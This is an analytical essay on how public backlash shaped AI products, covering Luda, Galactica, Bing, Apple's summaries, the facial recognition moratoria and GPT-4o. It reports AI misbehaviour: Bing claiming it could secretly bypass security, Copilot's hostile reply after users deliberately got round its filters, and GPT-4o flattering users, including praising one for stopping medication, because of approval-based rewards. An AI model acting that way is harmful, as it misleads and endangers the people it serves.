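The Luda that Scatter Lab relaunched in October 2022 used different data. By August 2021 the company said it had erased everything it had collected to build the first version. This did not include the original chat logs in the two apps, which, under its January 2021 plan, it would delete only if a user asked. By August 2021 it had also rewritten the terms of Science of Love and was asking users for consent again, which suggests that the new Luda also learned from private conversations, but from people who had agreed. The company replaced personal details with pseudonyms and left out information about gender and age, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*.

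Scatter Lab also changed the model. Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the new Luda composes its own sentences, and that Scatter Lab says it blocks the bot from sending sentences people wrote. A separate detector looks for abusive messages from users and triggers prepared answers such as "Isn't that a prejudice?" If the company's account is accurate, it removed the main causes of the privacy harm, the missing consent and the replies copied from real chats. Some risk remains because models that write their own sentences occasionally reproduce text from their training data.

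The evidence on offensive replies is thinner. Scatter Lab rated 99.56% of a random sample of the new Luda's replies as safe, above its target of 99%. That is roughly one unsafe reply in 230, so someone who exchanged 300 messages with Luda in a day, as some users did, could expect to see one. There seems to be no independent re-test, and without a matching figure for the first Luda, this one can't be used to measure how much the bot improved.

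People whose messages went into the first version waited much longer for a remedy. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded those who had sued up to 400,000 won each, about $300, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected Scatter Lab's argument that it had disguised the data well enough, and the company appealed.

By then it had a more popular product, Zeta, which it launched in April 2024 and which lets users invent characters and act out stories with them. Of Zeta's first million users, 87% were in their teens or twenties, and people spent an average of 130 minutes a day on it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Zeta' with AI Character Conversations Reaches 1 Million Users*. Zeta's safeguards included a keyword filter, the kind of measure that Kim had called insufficient for Luda.

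In April 2025, a reporter tried Zeta for The Asia Business Daily's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* and found characters that swore at users and a stalker character that hid a camera in a men's locker room. Anyone aged 14 or over could use the app. Characters in a rival app from Naver Webtoon objected when the reporter swore at them. This was one person's trial, and fictional crimes are different from slurs about real groups. But Scatter Lab had learned in 2021 that users will push a character towards abuse, and it still relied partly on blocked words in Zeta, which was used mostly by young people.

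### Galactica

In November 2022 Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model it had trained on 48 million scientific articles. People could ask it to summarise research, solve equations or write a paper. Because a language model works by predicting which words are likely to come next, it can produce a reference that has the right form and a plausible author but belongs to no real article. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* called Galactica's output "alarmingly plausible nonsense". Meta's website had warned that Galactica could invent things and advised users to check its answers.

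Meta's Galactica demonstration lasted two or three days, depending on how one counts. The team's announcement, reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), thanked people for their feedback and gave no reason for the pause. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" According to Gizmodo, the team had been distraught at the abuse on Twitter. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributes the withdrawal to the model's invented content and poor performance.

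When Meta withdrew the Galactica demo, it changed only who could easily use the model. Researchers who wanted to reproduce the results could still get the models, and the code stayed open to anyone. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, had worried about authoritative-looking papers full of falsehoods, according to *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*. Withdrawing the demo stopped casual visitors to the website from generating such papers there, but someone who wanted to produce them in bulk still could.

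Meta's competitor OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks after Meta's withdrawal. ChatGPT also invented facts and references, and it soon had millions of users.

### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, first for a limited group of testers. The chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he did not love his wife, and in another conversation it claimed it could secretly bypass people's security, according to *Bing Unbound*.

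About a week after the launch, Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could go wrong because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and tended to pick up the user's tone. Users could therefore still push a Microsoft chatbot into bad behaviour, as they had with Tay, but with Bing the effect was confined to one person's conversation.

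On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. The limit was crude, but it addressed the cause Microsoft had described, since a conversation has little time to drift in five exchanges.

Public pressure had led Microsoft to limit the length of Bing chats. Within days many users had asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised the limit to six exchanges per session and 60 per day, partly in response. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported that the limit was 30 per session and 300 per day by June.

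The June limit was twice the length at which Microsoft had first noticed problems. The company may have improved the model enough to make this safe, or it may have accepted more risk. Outsiders could not tell which, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of Bing's behaviour after five, 15 and 30 exchanges.

Microsoft did add other protections. In *The new Bing* (2023), it described written instructions that guide the model. It also described classifiers, separate programs that flag harmful text so that Bing can withhold it or change the subject. cloud4scieng, an outside user, recorded similar behavior in *A Fascinating Chat with New Bing* (2023). On 14 February, Bing discussed how it used logic. By 25 March, it would start to answer the same kind of question, cut itself off and say it preferred to talk about something else.

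Similar failures returned a year later. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, had told a user who described having post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died. Microsoft replied that people had deliberately written prompts to get round its safety systems, and that it had strengthened its filters. Replies that users provoke on purpose matter less than unprompted ones, but Microsoft had again responded by changing the filter.

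### Apple's news summaries

Apple's notification summaries contained errors even when users weren't trying to provoke them. In late 2024, iPhones began using a small AI model on the phone to condense several notifications from one app into a line or two. In December, the BBC complained that a summary under its name had falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. In January, another summary named the winner of a darts championship before the final had started. A third falsely stated that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the BBC's story was about a different tennis player.

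Apple said on 6 January 2025 that an update would label notification summaries more clearly. Ten days later, in a test version of its software, it switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. News summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users now choose whether to have them, and the phone warns that summarising may change the meaning of a headline.

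The warning is true but hard to act on, because someone reading a summary on a locked screen has to open the article to find out whether the summary is wrong. Making the feature optional probably helps more, since fewer people will receive false headlines. But it only partly answers the BBC's complaint, because readers who accept the risk of a wrong headline for themselves cannot accept it for the news organisation whose name appears beside it.

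Apple had also updated its models by then, so errors may have become rarer. The company does not appear to have published an error rate for the summaries before or after the pause. A tester could measure both rates fairly easily by sending the same few thousand headlines to phones with the old and new software and counting the summaries that changed the meaning.

### Did other companies learn from these failures?

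Rivals knew about Tay. By 2022 Meta's researchers had worked on ways for a chatbot to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. That August Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 for the public to try, and it made anti-Semitic remarks anyway. Meta had looked for this failure and released the chatbot with a warning, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the remarks. Meyer (2022) reported in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* that Meta defended the release. Galactica followed three months later, and Vice listed it in *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* as the latest of several embarrassments at the company. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler, which xAI blamed partly on instructions that led it to echo other users' posts.

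The Bing episode seems to have had more effect. When Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, it said it had capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep them helpful and on topic. Google may have planned the cap independently, but it announced it less than five weeks after Microsoft introduced its own. A cap is also easy to copy because it is inexpensive and requires no research.

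Testing for invented facts came before the scandal. Microsoft started examining GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing, in the summer of 2022, months before Galactica, and it built a measure of how often Bing's answers went beyond the web pages it had found. In an April 2023 document, Microsoft acknowledged that this still happened, particularly with calculations, company finances, dates and prices. Microsoft learned from its measurements where the problem was worst, but still released the product.

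In South Korea, the government shared the lesson with other companies. The privacy regulator published a checklist for AI developers in 2021 that drew on actual privacy violations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Preventing a Second Lee Ruda Incident*. In 2022, Scatter Lab presented its own chatbot ethics checklist at a forum with other AI firms, according to the same newspaper's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*. Nobody seems to have checked how many companies used either checklist before a launch.

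OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025 and tested each other's models. On questions designed to elicit invented facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the time when they were unsure. OpenAI's models declined far less often and got more answers wrong. This was close to an independent re-test, though both companies had agreed to it and the models were already on sale.

### Invented facts and long conversations since 2025

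Invented facts have become less common, but not steadily. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI said o3 made more claims overall, and so more right and wrong ones. That August, it reported that GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering and could search the web, was about 80% less likely than o3 to make a factual error on typical requests.

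Chatbots give false answers partly because of how developers score them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai and colleagues pointed out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model would score better by declining to answer. Companies compete on these tests, so no single company can change the scoring by itself after a scandal.

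Chatbots still make mistakes about the news. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an evaluation in which journalists from 22 broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The evaluation used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better, but this was more than two years after Microsoft had told Bing's users to check its sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems.

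Long conversations also remain a problem. Laban and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, tested 15 models for *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They reported that performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions for a task were spread over several messages instead of given in one. This resembles the confusion Microsoft described in February 2023, although the tasks were ordinary ones such as writing code and the researchers were not looking for hostile replies.

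In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. For example, it might correctly suggest a crisis line at first but break its rules many messages later. In October, OpenAI said its latest model behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI ran the test itself, and because the cases were difficult, the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary long conversations fail.

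## Did the halts on facial recognition last?

Apple brought back its news summaries after eight months. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on selling facial recognition in the same week of June 2020. More than six years later, we can see whether they kept those limits and who sold the technology in the meantime.

The dispute was mostly about software that compares faces. A bank might use it to make a single comparison, between a customer's selfie and their passport photo. Police usually have a photograph of someone they can't name, so the software compares it with every face in a database and returns the most similar ones. With so many comparisons, even a very low error rate can produce many wrong matches.

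### Two years of pressure on Amazon

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published records showing that Amazon was selling Rekognition, its image analysis service, to police in Orlando, Florida, and to the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. According to Privacy SOS, about 70 organisations, hundreds of thousands of petitioners and some shareholders asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments, and employees later joined them.

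Amazon's general manager of artificial intelligence defended Rekognition, writing that customers had used it to prevent trafficking and reunite missing children with their families, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon general manager of artificial intelligence highlights positive uses of Rekognition* (2018). He added that other companies offered such a service, so anyone who wanted Amazon to withdraw had to explain why the police would not buy from one of them.

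That July the ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. It wrongly matched 28 of them, who were "disproportionately people of color", according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. If each of the 28 had a single false match, the error rate across the roughly 13.4 million comparisons was about one in 480,000, but the software still linked one member in 19 to a stranger's mugshot.

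Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, although Amazon advised police to use 95%. A higher threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. But Amazon didn't require police to follow its advice, and the Washington County sheriff's office told Gizmodo in 2019 that it used no threshold.

In 2019 a group of researchers also asked Amazon to stop selling to the police, citing Raji and Buolamwini's finding that Rekognition often misclassified darker-skinned women. Amazon disputed the research. At that year's annual meeting, a proposal to halt sales to governments won about 2% of shareholder votes. After two years of criticism, Amazon had not restricted police use of Rekognition.

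### What the companies announced in June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He also said IBM opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

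Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software. It would still let organisations such as Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, use the software to help rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Amazon hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a strong law grounded in human rights.

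Microsoft's announcement ended no sales, because the company was not selling facial recognition to US police departments at the time, according to its president, Brad Smith. Amazon did lose some police use when the Washington County sheriff's office suspended its use of Rekognition. Later that month, Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* described the three announcements as largely symbolic. American police mostly bought the technology from less well-known companies, including NEC, Cognitec, Rank One Computing and Clearview AI, and none of these had stopped selling it.

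### Amazon's narrow promise

Amazon's halt outlasted its original year. In May 2021 the company extended it indefinitely without explanation, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The halt was still in Amazon's terms of service of 11 May 2026, so the company has done well at keeping the policy after attention passed.

But the halt covers less than Amazon's announcement suggested. In June 2020 Amazon wrote of "police use" of its technology. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms and found no mention of the moratorium on 24 June. Two days later the terms included it, but only for criminal investigations.

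In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department's inventory of its AI systems included an early-stage FBI project called Tyr, which used Rekognition. The department wrote that the FBI would customise the tool to find images containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information", and did not mention faces.

Critics suspected that Amazon had broken its promise. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium, which covered "police departments' use" of face comparison in criminal investigations, and said that Rekognition had many functions unrelated to faces. Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from the face functions. Amazon answered neither question, and the FBI declined to comment. Customers need separate permissions for different functions, so the FBI could have used Rekognition to look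 for guns without being able to analyse faces.

The terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, suggest that Amazon could let the FBI compare faces without breaking its promise. The moratorium applies to "police departments". A separate clause allows a "Law Enforcement Agency", defined as a government body whose main job is investigating crime, to compare faces in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's rights. The agency must also publish a description of how it uses the technology and, except in emergencies, get independent approval, such as a warrant, for sustained surveillance of a person.

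Those conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every agency they mention, so Amazon seems to expect some agencies that investigate crimes to use face comparison. The FBI is an obvious candidate, but there is no public evidence that it has used face comparison under Project Tyr.

Claims about other countries are harder to settle. Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee who sued Amazon in Britain, said the company had sold Rekognition's facial recognition to British police and that they had run it against millions of mugshots. Amazon denied breaching its moratorium. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported that nobody had yet verified Forrest's documents, and that some of them seemed to count any use of AWS as use of Rekognition.

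In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers for a facial recognition project early in the Gaza war. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) reports that staff opposed to Amazon's work with Israel then started a petition to end such sales. Even if the *Guardian* report is accurate, Amazon may have kept its 2020 promise, which was about police use, not military use.

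In reply, an AWS spokesperson told the *Guardian* that the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Amazon can refuse an account to a police department that signs up under its own name, but if it can't see what customers do, it would struggle to notice a contractor who runs face searches for the police. Outsiders have even less chance of checking.

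### IBM's British contract and Microsoft's exclusion of the police

IBM gave up "general purpose" facial recognition, which left room for systems built for a particular customer. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration. Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reported that the contract was for a system that would offer facial recognition to immigration and police officials. WRAL TechWire (2023) reported that IBM would take over a matching platform built by Fujitsu and add new search functions.

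An IBM spokesperson said the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment on facial recognition", but Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK called it a reversal. Biometric Update noted that the dispute was partly about one-to-many matching, which can identify a stranger and which some observers thought IBM's promise ruled out.

Krishna's letter described a risk from what governments might do with facial recognition, and they can do the same things with a custom-built system. IBM can defend itself on the literal wording, since a system designed for one ministry is not a product on general sale. But British police and immigration officers gained a new supplier, a company widely known for having left the business.

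TechSpot reported that Krishna's letter, which contained IBM's promise, apparently disappeared from the company's website in early 2022. The deadline for the Home Office tender was 25 May 2022, according to BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023). The timing may be a coincidence, as companies often delete old posts. The contract runs until June 2028.

Microsoft has done more to enforce its rule. According to Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?*, customers may not use its facial recognition "by or for" an American police department, and must agree to this before they can set up the service. The word "for" extends the ban to contractors. Since 2022 customers have also had to apply for access, so Microsoft can refuse them. Quartz reported that in 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to the service through which businesses use OpenAI's models, and also barred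 police anywhere in the world from using that service for certain kinds of real-time facial recognition.

The main ban still covers only American police departments. Documents the ACLU published in June 2020 showed that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell facial recognition to the US Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency. Microsoft's announcement that month mentioned only police departments.

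Microsoft also retired the features that guessed a person's gender and emotions, because misuse could lead to stereotyping or discrimination. It had repaired its gender classifier after Gender Shades, but even an accurate classifier can do harm, and retiring it removed that harm too.

| Company | Limit announced in June 2020 | What the limit left open | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | No "general purpose" facial recognition | Systems built for one customer | UK Home Office contract runs to June 2028 |
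| Amazon | No police use of its facial recognition for one year | Searches for missing people; since late June 2020, anything outside criminal investigations | In force with no end date, for police departments only |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments until a strong law exists | Police in other countries | In force; customers must accept it before use |

### Did police use fall?

All three companies can say they kept their commitments, at least as they now define them. But people who objected to police facial recognition wanted less of it, and the available figures suggest its use has grown.

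Clearview AI is the best-known specialist seller. It copies photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them, so a search can identify someone who has never been arrested. In January 2020, when the *New York Times* revealed how it worked, Clearview had about three billion images and said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. Its chief executive told the BBC in March 2023 that it had 30 billion images and had run nearly a million searches for American police. By mid-2024 the company claimed 50 billion images and two million searches.

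These numbers come from Clearview, which has a commercial reason to overstate them, but police accounts suggest that the use is real. Miami's police told the BBC that they searched Clearview about 450 times a year and that it had helped solve several murders.

The backlash against Clearview was at least as fierce as the one against Amazon, and it changed who could buy the product. In May 2020 the company said it would cancel the accounts of private businesses and deal only with law enforcement and other government bodies. A 2022 settlement with the ACLU made most of that restriction binding across the United States. The restriction probably kept shops and employers from looking people up, but it also gave Clearview a strong reason to concentrate on the police.

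Federal agencies also used specialist sellers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments made about 63,000 searches through outside facial recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022. They made about 60,000 of those before they required any training. By 2025 immigration officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the street by their faces. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that the app had been used for more than 100,000 scans in the field. The Department of Homeland Security has named NEC, which made no promise in 2020, as the app's supplier.

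British police used facial recognition to search the national database 252,798 times in 2024, up from 138,720 in 2023, according to the *Guardian*. Police cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before.

This evidence does not prove that the halts led police to switch to other sellers. Nobody seems to have tracked what the forces that used Rekognition before June 2020 bought afterwards. Most forces had no Amazon or Microsoft contract to replace. They already used other sellers, and the halts did not stop those sellers from growing. The halts therefore look more like a withdrawal from a market the three companies had barely entered than a failed barrier.

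### Wrongful arrests

The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. Police made three of these arrests before the June 2020 announcements and five after. In the cases where the seller is known, it was not one of the three companies. Detroit police relied on software from DataWorks Plus when they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over stolen watches. After a search with Clearview, Randal Reid spent nearly a week in jail in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited.

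*Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the ACLU filed two more wrongful-arrest suits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida. These cases may overlap with the eight the *Post* reported.

Eight cases in several years is a small number beside millions of searches, but the true number is certainly higher. Police often don't tell defendants that software suggested their name, so someone who pleads guilty or whose case collapses may never learn of it. For the same reason, three cases before and five after can't show that the rate went up. The cases do show how the errors happen. A search returns the most similar face in the database even when the culprit isn't in it. Police then put that person's photograph in a line-up, and the witness picks out someone who was chosen for resembling the culprit. The *Post* found that basic checks, such as asking for an alibi, would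 have cleared most of the eight before their arrest.

### City bans

Campaigners had more success with city councils than with the companies. San Francisco passed the first American ban on police use of facial recognition in May 2019, and about 18 cities had one by the end of 2020. Five more passed bans in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023. Murders in the United States had risen by nearly 30% in 2020, and the pressure on councils shifted from restraining the police to equipping them. Virginia barred most local police from using the technology in 2021 but allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022.

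For years, the New Orleans police denied using facial recognition. In late 2020 they acknowledged that they had used it through other agencies, and the city council banned it that December. In July 2022, with the murder rate among the country's highest, the council voted to let the police use it for serious crimes. Officers had to send each photograph to a state intelligence centre, where trained staff ran the search, and the department had to report its use to the council.

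Politico obtained the reports for October 2022 to August 2023, which covered 15 searches, nearly all for Black suspects. Nine searches found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. The searches led to one arrest. The new rules seem to have kept use low and made it possible to see how little the searches achieved.

Meanwhile the police were using a second system outside those rules. Project NOLA, a private non-profit founded by a former police officer, runs a network of cameras across the city. The *Washington Post* revealed in May 2025 that more than 200 of them had facial recognition. Since early 2023 the software had compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent an alert to officers' phones when it found a likely match. The alerts had played a part in at least 34 arrests, most of which the police had left out of their reports to the council.

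The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025, while the *Post* was investigating, so that the department could check whether they complied with the ordinance. They almost certainly did not, because the ordinance was written for searches about one suspect and the cameras scanned everybody. But Project NOLA kept its cameras running. When ten men escaped from the city's jail that May, the network spotted one or two of them in the French Quarter and alerted the state police, who caught one. The arrest was a real benefit and made the network more popular. Live facial recognition had continued in New Orleans despite the ban, the 2022 rules and the pause.

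New Orleans is the clearest case of displacement here, although the work and its risk moved from the police department to a private group rather than from one seller to another. The city council controlled what the police could do, but it didn't control the private group.

Police elsewhere have also had other agencies run searches for them, on a smaller scale. In 2024 the *Washington Post* found that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times after their city's 2020 ban. These numbers are small for large cities over four years, which suggests that the bans suppressed most use even where officers got round them.

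Bans have started again since. In Milwaukee, the police had considered giving the company Biometrica about 2.5 million mugshots in return for access to facial recognition. Most city council members objected, residents spoke against the plan at public hearings, and a ban followed in February 2026. The police had not yet signed the deal, so opponents could stop it without asking anyone to give up a working tool, which had been the difficulty in New Orleans. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has endorsed a bill to ban facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops, according to the campaign group S.T.O.P.

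### Facebook's face recognition and Meta's glasses

Meta closed a much larger system in November 2021. For about a decade, Facebook had recognised people in users' photographs and suggested their names. Meta cited public concern and the lack of clear rules, and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect data about someone's face, and in February 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and users in the state. Facebook had kept its face recognition feature running through years of criticism and shut it down nine months after the settlement, so the law deserves at least as much credit as the backlash. Deleting the face templates was still a substantial change, because Meta could have kept them for users outside Illinois.

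Meta kept the underlying software, as the *New York Times* reported at the time, and did not rule out using it again. In October 2024 it began testing facial recognition to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces, and to let people locked out of their accounts prove their identity with a video selfie. These uses are much narrower than the old one and protect the people whose faces the software examines, but they show that Meta had closed a product without giving up the technology.

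Meta's next planned use was closer to what critics had feared. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the company was planning a feature called Name Tag, which would let people wearing its smart glasses identify those they looked at. According to the *Times*, an internal document suggested that the political climate made it a good time to launch, because groups likely to object would be busy with other things. If that account is accurate, Meta's planners thought the strength of the backlash would depend on how much time critics had, and they seem to have expected it to fade.

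On 4 June 2026 Wired reported that it had found code for the unreleased facial recognition feature in Meta's AI app, which people use to operate the company's smart glasses (Campbell 2026, *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*). The app was on about 50 million phones, and Meta had said the feature "does not exist" (Constantin 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Meta quietly removed the code within days (Miller 2026, *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

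Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, credited public outcry for Meta's removal of the facial recognition code from its app. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, but the timing supports their claim. Anyone with the skills to inspect the app can easily verify the removal by looking for the code in each new version. However, the removal protected people from a feature that wasn't yet on, and Meta can keep developing the software on its own computers and put it back in an update. Meta doesn't seem to have launched the feature since.

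In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a public face search engine and identified strangers on the street within a minute or two. They did not release their program. It used the glasses' camera but no facial recognition from Meta, so if Meta permanently left that feature out, identifying strangers would be less common and less convenient, but still possible.

### Did the halts buy time?

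Defenders of the halts can argue that they were worthwhile even if they didn't reduce police use everywhere, as long as others used the time to write rules or improve the software. Amazon and Microsoft both said they were waiting for legislation.

Congress did not use Amazon's one-year pause to pass rules. In September 2026, lawmakers reintroduced a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress to use biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Supporters introduced the first version in June 2020, the same month Amazon asked for rules. Amazon's pause has now lasted more than six years, and Microsoft's condition is still unmet.

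State and local law did advance. Boston banned government use of facial recognition two weeks after Amazon's announcement, and Portland, Oregon, went further that September by also banning it in shops, restaurants and other private businesses open to the public. Maine passed a strict state law in 2021. Neither Boston nor Portland appears to have repealed its ban. The three companies' announcements may have helped these laws pass by making it harder to call the critics extreme.

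But San Francisco, Oakland and several other cities had acted in 2019, when all three companies still opposed or ignored calls for a halt. The protests after Floyd's death more likely caused both the halts and the bans that followed. Amazon also did not always support such bans. OneZero, a technology publication, reported that the company spent $24,000 lobbying the Portland council over the city's ban in 2020, after announcing its own moratorium. Portland's ban on private use would have gone well beyond anything Amazon had promised.

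The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. Matching algorithms have improved a great deal since 2018, according to tests by the standards agency NIST, but most of the improvement came from vendors who never stopped selling. NIST confirmed to FedScoop in 2024 that Amazon, despite its halt, had not submitted its algorithms for testing.

Larger databases also offset some of the gain in accuracy. In the ACLU's test, false matches were rare per comparison but common per search, because each search made 25,000 comparisons. Clearview's collection grew from three billion images to 50 billion in about four years. With the same match threshold, its software would have to make false matches about 17 times less often per comparison to keep the number of wrong faces per search the same. The real effect is smaller, because sellers can raise the threshold and many of the images show the same people. Even so,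 a more accurate algorithm doesn't guarantee fewer innocent people in a line-up.

Some critics never saw accuracy as the main issue. The EFF has long held that police face recognition is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Software that never made a mistake would have prevented Williams's arrest, but it would also identify every person at a protest. Better accuracy can only make that second harm worse, and of the measures companies and cities have tried since 2018, only restrictions on use address it.

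## Does public anger follow the danger?

In 2020, the pressure over facial recognition fell hardest on three famous companies that sold little of it to the police. In the long run, backlash can make an industry safer by changing which products survive, but only if it hits dangerous products harder than harmless ones. Companies learn to avoid embarrassment if backlash mostly hits embarrassing products.

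Nobody seems to have measured public anger and danger together across many AI products. But in a few well-documented cases, there is some evidence about the harm that is independent of the public reaction.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o, then its main model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. According to the BBC, it told a user who had stopped taking their medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could endanger people's mental health.

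OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this came about. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, so the new signal favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

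Users' approval also helped the update pass OpenAI's launch checks. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the ratings and habits of a small share of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The company sided with the users who had liked the update, and later admitted this was the wrong call.

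Once everyone had the update, people posted screenshots of the model's most absurd praise. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In this case the public was angry about something dangerous, and it helped that the flattery was crude enough to prove with a screenshot.

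In a short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and thanked the users who had spoken up. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but was delighted with OpenAI's longer account a few days later, which he compared to the report engineers write after an outage.

OpenAI promised to change its launch process as well as the model. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. If OpenAI has kept these promises, it has changed the process that caused the failure. Outsiders can measure flattery in the models it releases, but they cannot see whether a tester's doubts have since stopped a launch.

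### The protest to bring GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users complained of losing models that had served them as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued it, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. VentureBeat reported soon afterwards that every paying user could choose it again without changing a setting, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

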